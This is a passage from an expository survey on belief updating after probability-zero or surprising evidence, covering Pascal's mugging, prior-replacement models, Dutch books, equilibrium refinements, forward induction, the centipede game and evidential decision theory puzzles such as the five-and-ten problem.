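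Yudkowsky considers two responses to the Muggle's problem. The first follows Bayes' rule. If the portal is a billion times as probable when the stranger is honest, seeing it raises the probability that the stranger is honest from 1/N to a billion divided by N. With N lives at stake, the expected value is a billion lives, so the agent pays while remaining practically certain that the stranger is lying. Its decision now depends on the strength of the evidence, but Yudkowsky is uneasy about handing over money on that basis.

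He prefers to say that the portal would show that his prior had been wrong. Somebody who gives a claim a probability of 10^−100 and then meets evidence of 10^10 to 1 in its favour should re-examine both the evidence and the reasoning behind the original number, rather than settle on 10^−90. People with well-calibrated priors should almost never be in that position. Yudkowsky compares this to a person who gives a theorem a credence of 1/2, then sees a lemma that makes it obvious and realises that their axioms had supported it all along.

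The stranger has a good answer. For any hypothesis H and evidence E, a coherent agent must have

P(H) ≥ P(H given E) × P(E)

If seeing the portal would make the agent assign the offer a probability of one half, and the portal has a probability of one in a billion, then the offer already has a probability of at least one in two billion. With a googolplex lives at stake, the agent should pay now, before any portal appears. Yudkowsky accepts that his position is incoherent in this sense. He says that a reasoner with limited computing power can discover its mistakes only by seeing real evidence, not by imagining it. He also declines to raise the prior in advance to allow for error, because doing the same for every equally strange story would make the probabilities add up to more than 1.

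This seems a fair account of a person who does not know how they would react to a hole in the sky. It works less well as a design for an artificial agent, which is one of Yudkowsky's purposes, because a designer who writes down the rule for reconsidering priors has decided the agent's reaction in advance. The stranger could read the rule and exploit the difference between the agent's current and future credences. Yudkowsky calls this part of the proposal underspecified and the whole problem wide open.

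One might object that how much good an act would do isn't evidence about whether the stranger is lying, so it shouldn't determine the penalty. A bounded utility function, in which additional lives eventually add almost no utility, would make the penalty unnecessary, but the agent would then be nearly indifferent between saving a googolplex people and saving many more. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends extreme confidence that the stranger is lying or mistaken, but grants that such priors would still permit some long-shot gambles.

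### Testing a prior and replacing it

Economists have worked out explicit rules for an agent that reconsiders its prior after a surprise. *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva 2010) presents a model with three parts: a set of priors the agent finds conceivable, a second-order prior that measures how plausible each one is, and a threshold between 0 and 1. The agent proceeds as follows.

1. It adopts the single most plausible prior and acts on that prior alone.
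2. When evidence arrives, it checks what probability the adopted prior gave to that evidence. If this was above the threshold, the agent conditions in the usual way.
3. If the probability was at or below the threshold, the agent returns to the second-order prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then adopts whichever prior now comes out as most plausible and conditions that prior on the evidence.

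Ortoleva describes an investor whose economic model assigns a very low probability to a financial crisis. After a crisis, the investor may start to doubt the model instead of updating within it.

Suppose an agent gives a second-order probability of 0.99 to the theory that a bag holds five red and five white balls, and 0.01 to the theory that it holds nine white balls and one green. The agent's threshold is 0.01. It draws balls with replacement, and they all come up white. The last column shows the results for an ordinary Bayesian with the same two theories, who would average them instead of choosing one.

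| White balls in a row | Probability of the run on the five-white theory | Ortoleva's agent: next ball white | Ordinary Bayesian: next ball white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

After seven white balls, the five-white theory fails the test, but Ortoleva's agent adopts it again because the initial odds of 99 to 1 in its favor still outweigh a likelihood ratio of 61 against it. The eighth white ball pushes the ratio above 99, and the agent's credence that the next ball will be white jumps from 0.50 to 0.90. The averaging agent's credence approaches 0.90 gradually. If the very first ball is green, both agents become certain that they have the nine-white bag. Ortoleva's agent has to replace its prior, which gave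 green probability 0, while the averaging agent gave green a probability of 0.001 and can condition on it.

With the threshold at 0, Ortoleva's agent is an ordinary Bayesian until something with probability 0 happens. It then switches to a reserve prior, much as an agent with lexicographic probabilities does. The model assumes that any evidence that might arrive has positive probability under at least one prior in the set. It therefore covers an agent that already had another theory in reserve, but not one that never thought of a bag with a green ball.

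Ortoleva gives several reasons why someone might act on one theory instead of averaging all the available theories. Working out the predictions of each theory takes effort, and a combination of many theories may fit the past too closely and predict badly. These reasons are good for an investor with limited time but weak for an agent that can do the sums in the table.

Ortoleva also derives the model from assumptions about choice. Bayesian updating follows from dynamic consistency, which says that learning A should not change how an agent ranks two acts that differ only if A is true. Ortoleva replaces this with a condition that forbids certain loops. For example, if an agent would be sure of B on learning A, sure of C on learning B, and sure of A on learning C, it must have the same preferences after learning A as after learning C. The model describes exactly the agents that satisfy this condition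 and some standard conditions, and the threshold can be 0 exactly when they are also dynamically consistent.

Weinstein objects that the new condition is very weak. If the agent always keeps some credence in every possibility its evidence allows, the loops can occur only if A, B and C are the same proposition, so the condition rules out nothing. The threshold can also be arbitrarily close to 1. The axioms therefore do little to determine when a replacement is reasonable, and the model is best seen as a way to describe replacement.

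### The nearest belief and the unforeseen possibility

Earman mentioned that one way to select a posterior might be to change beliefs as little as possible. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Inertial Updating*, make this idea precise. When the agent learns E, it adopts the probability assignment closest to its prior among those that make E certain. This works even if E had probability 0, provided that the agent's distance measure covers such cases.

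The result depends on the distance measure. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to a bag of ten red balls, 0.4 to the five-white bag and 0 to the nine-white bag, and then learns that the balls are not all red. One family of distances reproduces Bayes' rule, so the five-white bag goes to 1. With ordinary geometric distance, the agent divides the all-red bag's 0.6 equally between the other two, which gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The nine-white bag therefore rises from 0 to 0.3, though the only evidence in its favour is that the all-red bag has been ruled out.

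Another of their distances makes the agent combine two priors, a main one and a backup. After learning E, the agent conditions both on E and averages the results, with weights proportional to the probabilities the two priors gave to E. The backup's influence grows smoothly as the evidence becomes more surprising, and the agent uses only the backup when the main prior gave E probability 0. A further version uses the backup only in that case.

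Dominiak and colleagues prove that the nearest-belief rule and Ortoleva's model allow exactly the same behaviour. Requiring the agent to change its beliefs as little as possible is therefore no more restrictive than letting it test and replace its prior. The agent's beliefs after the green ball still depend on the distance or second-order prior it chose beforehand.

Both approaches assume a complete list of possibilities. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, asks what an agent should believe when the evidence introduces a new possibility. Suppose a patient gives probability 1/2 to disease A, 1/4 to B and 1/4 to C. His doctor then tells him that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that the tests exclude C2. The patient can't condition on "A, B or C1" because he had no probability for it.

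Piermont's rule is to extend the old credences to the new possibilities and then condition. If the patient splits C's 1/4 evenly between its two variants, each gets 1/8, and after he excludes C2 his credences are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A different split would give different numbers, but A must stay twice as probable as B, because the news concerned neither of them. A's probability must also stay between 1/2 and 2/3. In an experiment on unforeseen events, Becker, Sofianos and Trautmann found that participants did not systematically depart from a similar ratio-preserving rule when the changed world kept elements of the old one.

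The rule constrains the agent less when the new information is compatible with every possibility it had considered. If the patient learned only that his symptoms have a newly discovered feature that might occur with any of the three diseases, he could extend his credences to favour whichever disease he liked. Piermont's only remaining restriction is that whatever had probability 0 keeps it. Even this restriction no longer applies when the agent's credences ruled out the evidence itself, so that no extension of them could give it positive probability. This happens when an agent that gave all its credence to red and white draws a green ball. If the agent had given some credence to "another colour", it could divide that credence among the other colours once it thought of them, and the restriction would still apply.

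### An experiment with suspects beyond suspicion

Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)*, tested whether people raise the probability of a hypothesis from zero. They ran two online experiments with students at the University of California, Irvine, 57 in one and 58 in the other. Participants read a story of about 620 words in which somebody steals jewellery from a woman called Jane. The other characters included her partner John, their son Chad, a cleaner, a gardener and a local burglar. Participants rated how probable it was that each character was the thief, with a separate entry for anyone else, and the ratings had to add up to 100%.

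In the first experiment, 76% of the participants put the probability of Chad's guilt at 0, and nobody put it above 10%. One group then learned that he had wrecked a friend's car and needed money to repair it. The average probability rose from 1.5% to 34%. The second experiment was similar, but with John as the suspect, who turned out to have secret gambling debts.

A rating of 0 might stand for a very small positive credence, so the jump alone does not prove a violation of Bayes' rule. Basieva and colleagues therefore used the fact that two ratios must be equal:

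P(guilty given motive) / P(guilty) = P(motive given guilty) / P(motive)

A separate group in each experiment provided the ratings for the right-hand side. These participants rated the claim about the motive, learned that the suspect was definitely the thief, and then rated the claim again.

| Average rating | Chad | John |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty, before the motive | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Guilty, given the motive | 34% | 39% |
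| Motive, before knowing who did it | 40% | 41% |
| Motive, given that he did it | 79% | 83% |

On these averages, the motive was about twice as probable if the suspect was guilty than if he was innocent, so the probability of his guilt should have doubled to about 3%, but it rose by a factor of more than 20. The difference between the two ratios was highly significant in both experiments, and it remained significant when the researchers excluded participants who did badly on simple comprehension questions.

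The weak point is the figure of about 40% for the motive. Participants gave it after reading the claim, and people tend to assume that a detail in a story is there for a reason. Before anyone mentioned a wrecked car, participants may have thought it quite unlikely that Chad had wrecked one and needed money. If that credence had been about 3.5%, Bayes' rule would raise the probability that Chad was guilty from 1.5% to 34%, which matches the average participant's change. The data show that people readily come to suspect someone they had dismissed, but it is less clear that they broke Bayes' rule.

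Basieva and colleagues also offer a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory but not the physics. It represents a state of belief as an arrow of length 1 in a space with one perpendicular direction for each suspect. The probability of a suspect is the square of the arrow's component in that suspect's direction. Updating on new evidence projects the arrow onto another direction and rescales it to length 1. If an investigator divides his belief between the first and second of three suspects, and a clue corresponds to the direction halfway between the second and the third, the update raises the third suspect's probability from 0 to 1/2 and leaves the second with the other 1/2.

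So the model permits jumps from zero. But the researchers calculated the projection for the jewellery case from ratings participants had already given, and they present it as proof that such a projection exists. The experiments therefore do not test the quantum model against other models that allow jumps, such as Ortoleva's.

### Whether it is irrational to replace a prior

Before any evidence arrives, an agent can assess a plan for responding to it by adding up the plan's payoffs in every possibility, weighted by their prior probabilities. Suppose that after a green ball somebody will offer the agent, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the next ball is white. The agent could plan to buy one ticket, none or a thousand. If every possibility with a green ball has probability 0, the payoffs there add nothing to the sum, so all of these plans have the same expected utility. The prior therefore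 gives the agent no reason to prefer one response to the green ball over another, and so no reason to keep the prior at that point or to choose any particular replacement.

This changes if the threshold is positive, because the agent then also replaces its prior after events to which the prior gave positive probability. For example, the agent that switches to the nine-white theory after eight white balls will then pay up to 90 cents for a ticket on white. By its initial prior the ticket is worth 50 cents, so a plan to pay 80 cents after eight whites has a 1/256 chance of overpaying by 30 cents. The expected loss is only about a tenth of a cent, but refusing is better. In general, each piece of evidence with positive probability contributes its own term to the sum, and the agent maximizes each term by acting on the prior conditioned on that evidence.

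How much this matters depends on whether the initial prior expressed everything the agent thought. Ortoleva's agent also gave some weight to the nine-white theory. If it averaged its theories, it would value the ticket at 71 cents after eight whites. By that standard, buying at 60 cents is a good deal, so the agent that switches does better than one that sticks to the five-white theory. At 80 cents, switching leads it to overpay.

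Someone who knows the agent's rule in advance can turn the small expected loss into a certain one with three trades, all at prices the agent considers fair at the time.

1. At the start, the agent sells for $50 a ticket that pays $100 if the ninth ball is white. The sale is void unless the first eight balls are white.
2. Also at the start, the agent pays about 16 cents for a ticket that pays $40 if the first eight balls are white.
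3. If the first eight are white, the agent switches theories and buys back the first ticket for $90.

If the eight white balls appear, the agent loses $40 on the ticket it sold and bought back, but recovers $40 from the other ticket. If they don't, it breaks even on the first ticket, and the other ticket is worthless. Its net loss is 16 cents in both cases, so this is a Dutch book.

Weinstein proves that the certain loss from such a Dutch book cannot exceed the initial probability that the agent will ever replace its prior, multiplied by the most it can gain or lose in total on bets made after a replacement. For example, if an agent has a 5% chance of replacing its prior and can gain or lose at most $100 on later bets, its certain loss is at most $5. It may be reasonable to accept such a loss in order to be able to abandon a bad theory. If the agent replaces its prior only after events of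 probability 0, the limit is $0, so nobody can make it lose in every case, though it may still fall short of strict coherence.

Ortoleva's threshold does not guarantee a small probability of replacement, because every possible sequence of events can be improbable. Seven draws of red or white can come out in 128 ways, and the five-white theory gives each a probability of 1/128, which is below a threshold of 0.01. Suppose the agent gives a second-order probability of 0.4 to the five-white theory and divides the other 0.6 equally among 128 theories, each of which says that a particular sequence of seven will repeat forever. The agent starts with the five-white theory because it is the most probable. But after any seven draws, it will adopt the theory that the sequence it has just seen will repeat. An agent that averaged its theories would have a credence of 0.6 that some sequence repeats, both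 before and after the draws. Its credence should stay the same because one of the 128 sequences was certain to fit the draws.

Statisticians know this as the problem of multiple testing. Weinstein's remedy is to plan each rejection before the evidence for it comes in. An agent who notices that the first six tosses of a coin have alternated between heads and tails may suspect a pattern, and can decide to abandon the fair-coin theory if the next ten tosses continue it. Under that theory, the chance of this happening is 1 in 1,024. If the probabilities of all the agent's planned rejections, each calculated under the theory when the plan is made, never add up to more than 5%, then the agent's overall chance of rejecting the theory if it is true is at most 5%. The agent does not have to list every possible pattern before the first toss.

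Following Bayes' rule can also produce poor predictions when the prior excludes the true hypothesis. Weinstein describes an agent who spreads its credence over every possible bias of a coin and assumes that the tosses are independent. If the coin alternates forever, the agent becomes more and more confident that it is fair, and never expects the next toss to differ from the last. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that some non-Bayesian rules can do better than Bayesian updating when an agent's model leaves out the truth. Departing from Bayes' rule is therefore not always a mistake in practice, though this does not justify replacing a prior at will.

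We can also assess a shift in belief by asking whether learning something could have produced it. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, extends a theorem of Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell about when a shift can be represented as conditioning on a proposition, which the agent may be unable to express. With finitely many possibilities, a single shift can be represented this way whenever no possibility goes from 0 to a positive probability. A jump from one in a million to 0.9 meets this condition, but the proposition learned must then have had a prior probability of at most about 1 in 900,000, by the same inequality that the stranger used in Pascal's mugging.

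If the agent also specifies all the posteriors it might end up with, its prior must be a weighted average of them. Huttegger takes a failed test as a sign, at least to a first approximation, that the shift is irrational and that no learning supports it. Raising the probability of the nine-white bag from 0 to 0.9 fails even the simpler test, however many white balls the agent has drawn. This objection is reasonable against an agent that changes its mind on a whim, but weaker against one that has found a mistake in its prior. An agent that drew thirty white balls and kept the nine-white bag at 0 would pass Huttegger's test, but it would keep paying 50 cents for a ticket on red.

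## Unexpected moves in games

In a game, what an agent would believe after another player's unexpected move can affect whether that player makes the move. The agent's response would depend on those beliefs, and the other player may avoid the move because of that response. By contrast, what an agent would believe after drawing a green ball has no effect on whether it draws one.

Suppose Ann can take a sure payoff of 2 or call a meeting with Bob. If she calls a meeting, each of them goes to one of two cafés without knowing where the other has gone. Ann prefers one café and Bob prefers the other, but they both get nothing if they miss each other. Ann's payoff comes first:

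| | Bob goes to Ann's café | Bob goes to his own café |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to her own café | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann goes to Bob's café | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In 1989, the game theorist Eric van Damme discussed a game with these payoffs. Bob's payoff when Ann takes the 2 doesn't matter, because he then has nothing to decide.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody would gain by changing only their own. In one equilibrium of this game, Ann calls a meeting and both go to her café. In another, Ann takes the 2 because if she called a meeting, Bob would go to his own café and she could get at most 1.

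If Ann is sure to take the 2, a meeting has probability 0, but her choice still depends on what Bob would do if she called one. Let q be his credence, given that she calls a meeting, that she has gone to her own café. Going there is worth q to him and going to his own café is worth 3(1 − q), so he should go to his own if q is below 3/4. Whether the equilibrium holds therefore depends on q, but the ratio formula gives q = 0/0, so Bob's prior does not determine it.

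### Beliefs as limits of small mistakes

In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten suggested treating an unexpected move as a slip, as if the player's hand had trembled. Every move then has a positive probability, so Bayes' rule applies after any move, and one can examine what happens as the probability of a slip shrinks to 0.

Suppose Ann plans to take the 2 and, if there is a meeting anyway, to go to Bob's café. At each choice she has a small probability ε of doing the opposite by mistake, and her mistakes are independent. The probability of a meeting is then ε, and the probability that there is a meeting and Ann goes to her own café is ε². By the ratio formula, q = ε²/ε = ε, which goes to 0 as ε does. Bob should conclude that Ann called the meeting by mistake and will follow the rest of her plan, so he should go to his own café. Ann is therefore right to take the 2, and the equilibrium survives.

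In Selten's definition, an equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if each player's strategy remains a best response along some sequence of ever smaller mistakes, in which every move has positive probability. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made the players' beliefs explicit. Their sequential equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs that meet two conditions:

1. At every point in the game, including points that nobody expects to reach, each player's strategy is optimal for the rest of the game given the player's beliefs.
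2. The beliefs are consistent, which means that they are the limit of the beliefs Bayes' rule gives for some sequence of shrinking mistakes.

Without the second condition, players could believe anything after an unexpected move. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) explains that a solution may then include strategies that are not an equilibrium of the part of the game that follows that move.

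Selten's requirement is slightly stricter. If Ann's sure payoff were 3 instead of 2, calling a meeting and going to her café with Bob would still be a sequential equilibrium, since she gets 3 either way. It would not be trembling-hand perfect, because any chance that Bob makes a mistake would make the sure 3 better. This difference depends on an exact tie, and *The algebraic geometry of perfect and sequential equilibrium* reports Kreps and Wilson's result that, for almost all payoffs, almost all sequential equilibria are also perfect.

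Consistency settles Bob's belief in the café game because Ann's mistakes at different moves are independent. In other games, the belief depends on which mistakes shrink faster. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) considers sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods, and a buyer who sees a price that no seller was supposed to ask. Suppose half the sellers have bad goods. If sellers with bad goods ask this price by mistake with probability ε and sellers with good goods do so with probability ε², the buyer's credence that the goods are bad is ε/(ε + ε²), which goes to 1 as ε goes to 0. If both groups make the mistake equally often, the credence is 1/2, and if the rates are swapped, it goes to 0. All three beliefs are consistent, so the definition leaves the buyer as much freedom as an agent has in choosing a second prior.

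*Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) proposes to remove this freedom by requiring players' strategies to be optimal under every consistent belief. An equilibrium would then fail if buyers refused an unexpected price only because they happened to associate it with bad goods. The proposal makes no difference in the café game, where only one belief is consistent with Ann's strategy.

Consistent beliefs also have a less obvious defect, which is that a player's belief after a surprise may not match any single hypothesis about the strategies the other players were following. Kreps and Wilson claimed that consistent beliefs always match such a hypothesis, but Kreps and Ramey (1987) showed in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that they need not, even though they are limits of beliefs based on small mistakes.

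### Reading the move as a plan

Bob could also assume that Ann called the meeting on purpose. She gave up a sure 2 to do so, and she can get at most 1 at his café, so it would make no sense for her to call a meeting and then go there. Calling a meeting and going to her own café is worth 3 times her credence that Bob will join her, which is more than 2 if that credence is above 2/3. If she acted deliberately, she must be going to her own café, and Bob should go there too. Ann can foresee this reasoning, so she should call the meeting and get 3.

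Game theorists use the term "forward induction" for various methods of inferring a player's future moves from past ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*.

| Bob's explanation of the meeting | His credence that Ann is at her own café | Value to Bob of Ann's café | Value to Bob of his own café | Ann's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann slipped | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 3 | 1 |
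| Ann planned it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Each explanation tends to be true if Ann expects Bob to believe it. If she expects him to suspect a slip, she will take the 2, so any meeting she calls is probably a slip. If she expects him to see a plan, she has a good reason to call a meeting, and he is right that she planned it.

If Bob gives both explanations some probability in advance, he can use Bayes' rule. Suppose he thinks that Ann would call a meeting by mistake one time in 1,000 and on purpose one time in 200. Once she calls one, a plan is five times as probable as a slip, so q is 5/6 and he should go to her café. As with tricks and marvels, only the ratio of the two small probabilities matters. In Selten's theory only slips have positive probability, so Bob would always conclude that Ann had slipped.

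When both explanations have probability 0, Bob has to decide which of his certainties to give up. He was certain that Ann was rational and that she expected him to go to his own café, but these cannot both be true if she called the meeting deliberately. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker describes players as having "epistemic priorities" that determine whether they treat a surprising move as an isolated mistake or as a sign of what the other player expects. Both an ordered list of priors and Ortoleva's second-order prior can represent either kind of player.

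Forward induction gives priority to the belief that players are rational. A player strongly believes something if they are certain of it at the start and stay certain for as long as their observations are consistent with it. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi showed in 2002 that common strong belief in rationality leads to a standard form of forward induction. Strong belief in rationality gives no guidance after a move that could not have been rational. If Ann's sure payoff were 4, no belief about Bob could justify calling a meeting, and Bob would have to consider that she had slipped.

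John Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection conflicts with forward induction. The theory holds that identical games should have identical solutions, however the players came to be in them. Once Ann has called the meeting, she can no longer take the 2, and the players face the same choices and payoffs as if nobody had offered it. But Bob has seen Ann turn down the 2, and a Bayesian predicting where she will go has no reason to ignore that evidence.

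### The centipede game

The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the centipede game in 1981. Two players take turns to stop the game or let it continue. Here is a short version:

| How the game ends | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at her first move | 20 | 10 |
| Bob stops | 10 | 40 |
| Ann stops at her second move | 40 | 30 |
| Ann continues at her second move | 25 | 45 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. Ann would stop at her second move, since stopping gives her 40 and continuing gives her 25. Bob foresees this, so he would stop and get 40 instead of 30. Ann foresees that, so she stops at once and gets 20 instead of 10. Both players would have done better if Ann and then Bob had continued, whatever Ann did next.

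Bob's move now has probability 0, but Ann's choice depends on what he would do if he got to move. The economist Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that rational players would not necessarily keep to backward induction after someone departed from it. If Ann continues, she has done something a rational Ann was not supposed to do, so Bob may wonder whether she will be rational next time. He should continue if his credence that she will continue again is above 2/3. If Ann thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that he will continue, she is right to continue.

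The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and the economist Philip Reny made the difficulty more precise. The backward-induction argument works if Ann and Bob are rational, Bob knows that Ann is rational, and Ann knows that Bob is rational and that he knows she is rational. But if Bob also knows everything Ann knows, he can work out that she will stop at once. If she then continues, something he thought he knew must be false.

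*Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) points out that Bob need not respond to Ann's unexpected move by doubting her rationality. He might instead doubt that she believes he is rational, or he might have a doubt at some higher level. What he doubts affects what he should do. If he thinks Ann is rational but expected him to continue, he should predict that she will stop at her second move, so he should stop now. Here, interpreting Ann's move as part of a sensible plan supports backward induction. Battigalli proved in 1997 that common strong belief in rationality leads to the same outcome as backward induction in every game where players see all earlier moves and no player gets the same payoff from two different endings.

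A surprising move refutes a combination of beliefs about what the opponent wants, expects and can work out, so it doesn't by itself show that the opponent is irrational.

### Aumann and Stalnaker

Aumann (1995) proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Critics objected to the proof's requirement that players choose rationally even at moves they know they will never reach.

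Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, showed that Ann stops at her first move even without that assumption, as long as it is common knowledge at the start that players will be rational at the moves they actually reach. Suppose the game could reach Ann's second move under this condition. She would stop there, so Bob would know at his move that continuing would get him 30. He would therefore stop, and the game could not reach Ann's second move. If Bob's move were the last one the game could reach, Ann would know that continuing would get her 10, so she would stop at her first move. The same argument works for a centipede game of any length.

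The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish what Bob should believe if Ann continues. Knowledge implies truth, so when Aumann's assumption holds, Ann stops and Bob never sees her continue. Aumann notes that in models with probabilities, knowledge must mean absolute certainty, not just a credence of 1. If Bob only has credence 1 that Ann will stop, he could be wrong.

Stalnaker asked what would happen if players could change their minds after a surprise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Joseph Halpern's version of an example. Ann and Bob again take turns, and we can suppose their payoffs are always equal. Each gets 2 if Ann stops at once, 1 if Bob stops, 0 if Ann stops at her second move, and 3 if nobody stops. By backward induction, everyone should continue. But suppose that if Ann continued, Bob would become unsure what she would do next. If his credence that she would continue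 again fell below 1/3, he would stop. Ann knows this, so she stops at once and they get 2 each.

Both players act rationally given the beliefs they would have at the time, and both know this, yet they miss the payoff of 3. Aumann judges choices at unreached moves by what players know at the start, whereas Stalnaker judges them by what players would believe if they reached those moves. Stalnaker's standard seems better for predicting how Bob would respond, because Bob would choose based on his beliefs at that point.

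One can still defend backward induction by assuming that, whatever has happened so far, players expect everyone to be rational from now on. This treats each surprise as an isolated slip, which becomes hard to believe if the surprises keep happening. Suppose that in a longer centipede game Bob thinks a rational Ann continues by mistake one time in 1,000, and that there is a one-in-a-million chance that Ann is someone who always continues. After she continues once, a slip is still about 1,000 times as probable as her being someone who always continues. After she continues twice, the two explanations are about equally probable, and after three times the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that she always continues.

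### Experiments

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, tested a game like the one with the cafés. One player could take a guaranteed payoff or play a coordination game in which the two players preferred different outcomes. The option changed how people played, but the researchers found "only limited support" for forward induction. Offering the option to one player also singles that player out, so both may settle on that player's favourite outcome without inferring anything from the rejected payoff.

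Balkenborg and Nagel (2015) ran the sessions for *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction* in Bonn in 1989 and 1990, with 154 students. Player 1 could take 7 points and leave player 2 with 4, or enter a bargaining game. In that game, the players could agree on 9 points for player 1 and 3 for player 2, or on 6 each, and they got nothing if their choices differed. Half the time, on average, a random move sent them straight to the bargaining game. No sensible player 1 gives up 7 points to get 6, so by forward induction, player 2 should take entering as a demand for 9 and accept 3. Balkenborg and Nagel say that the players "virtually" never reached this outcome.

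This is strong evidence against forward induction as a prediction for that game, but weaker evidence about how player 2 interprets a surprise. Many people consider an equal split fair, and player 2 might insist on it even after guessing player 1's plan. Player 1 may also not have thought that far ahead. Against an opponent who chooses at random, entering is worth at most 4.5 points, so taking the 7 is better. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) also discusses this point. Balkenborg and Nagel cite other experiments with results more favourable to forward induction. In some, it predicted well when people moved in sequence, but poorly when they saw the same game as a table of strategies.

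In a market-entry experiment, Brandts, Cabrales and Charness found that forward induction affected most participants' behaviour, but not strongly enough to determine the outcome. The established firm usually kept the market, contrary to the forward-induction prediction.

Experimenters can study responses to a surprise more easily if they can produce one. Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016), in *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, had people play against a computer that often departed from backward induction at its first move. Participants knew that the computer was choosing its best strategy given some belief about them. A follow-up with 50 students, *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017), explains how forward and backward induction can lead to different replies. In one game, the computer gives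 up a payoff that is better than anything it could get by stopping at its next turn. A participant using forward induction would infer that the computer plans to continue and would therefore continue too, whereas one using backward induction would stop.

Participants in the 2016 experiment appeared to use forward induction. But Ghosh and colleagues do not consider this conclusive, because most of the choices would also make sense if participants were guessing how willing the computer was to take risks in the rest of the game. Someone reasoning that way would look only at the payoffs still to come and could ignore the one the computer had given up.

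In *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, Wang (2015) asked players directly what they believed. The participants, 120 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, played 900 games. Half the participants played the short centipede game described above, and half played a version in which the payoffs always added up to 50. At the start, the second player stated a probability for each combination of what the first player would do and what the first player expected. The second player stated these probabilities again after learning that the first player had continued. More accurate answers earned more money.

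If second players strongly believed in the first player's rationality, they would now be certain that the first player had expected them to continue and planned to stop next time. Wang seldom observed this certainty. It was even rarer when the payoffs always added up to 50, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). In that version, continuing could not increase the total payoff, so there was one fewer sensible reason to continue.

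A second player who was 95% sure that the first player had a sensible plan would not have met the requirement of certainty. Many second players also doubted the first player's rationality before the game began. For them, continuing had a low but positive probability, so they could interpret it using Bayes' rule.

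## Evidential decision theory and acts the agent is certain not to perform

In the café game, Bob needed a belief about what would follow a move he was certain Ann would not make. Once an agent that uses EDT is certain which option it will take, it needs the same sort of belief about its other options.

### Pruss's loop and the value of information

In Pruss's coin example, an agent that knew it was perfectly rational could not calculate the $2 value of loading the coin towards tails, and so could not compare it with the $3 value of leaving the coin fair. Pruss then argues that an agent that can't compare its options has no guarantee of leaving the coin fair, so it can't be certain that it won't load it. Loading therefore has a positive probability again, the $2 value is defined, and the agent sees that it should leave the coin fair. This makes it certain once more that it won't load the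 coin, so it again can't calculate the value of loading.

A comment under Pruss's post suggests that the agent should do the calculation while it is still undecided, without using the conclusion as a premise. This seems right for a person who works out the answer gradually, but it doesn't help an agent that knows from the outset what it will do, for example because it can read its own program.

One possible reply is that nobody is perfectly rational, so every option always has some small chance of being chosen. Pruss objects that we need the idea of a perfectly rational agent to interpret a theorem by I. J. Good. On the usual reading of the theorem, and under some independence conditions, a perfectly rational choice made with more information is worth at least as much as one made with less. For example, suppose a coin has landed out of sight and the agent must bet $1 at even odds on one side.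 Either bet has an expected value of $0. If the agent may look first, it will bet on the side it sees and win $1.

The value of choosing after an observation is

the sum, over all observations E, of P(E) × the highest V(A given E) among the acts A

To find the act with the highest value, one needs a value for every act, including a bet on tails after seeing heads. A perfectly rational agent never makes that bet, so its value is undefined under the ratio formula.

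Good's theorem does not hold for imperfect agents. If looking flusters someone so much that they back the wrong side 60% of the time, looking costs them 20 cents on average. Pruss accepts the theorem as mathematics. He thinks one could probably restate it for agents that make fewer and fewer mistakes, much as game theorists treat an opponent's surprising move as the limit of increasingly rare mistakes, but he would rather not have to.

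### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may do worse with a definite but false belief about an act it won't perform than with an undefined value, which at least stops the calculation. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses the five-and-ten problem as a main example. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. Then P(it gets $10 given that it takes the $10) is 0/0, and the product rule allows any value.

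If the agent believes that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, the $5 looks best, so it takes the $5, as it predicted. Because it never takes the $10, it never sees evidence that would correct this belief.

Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent can also reach this position by valid logic. Their agent knows its own program and the rule that determines its payoff. It searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. The search can succeed even though the $10 is worth more, because in standard logic "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. If the agent takes the $5, every sentence of the form "if I take the $10, then q" is therefore true. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

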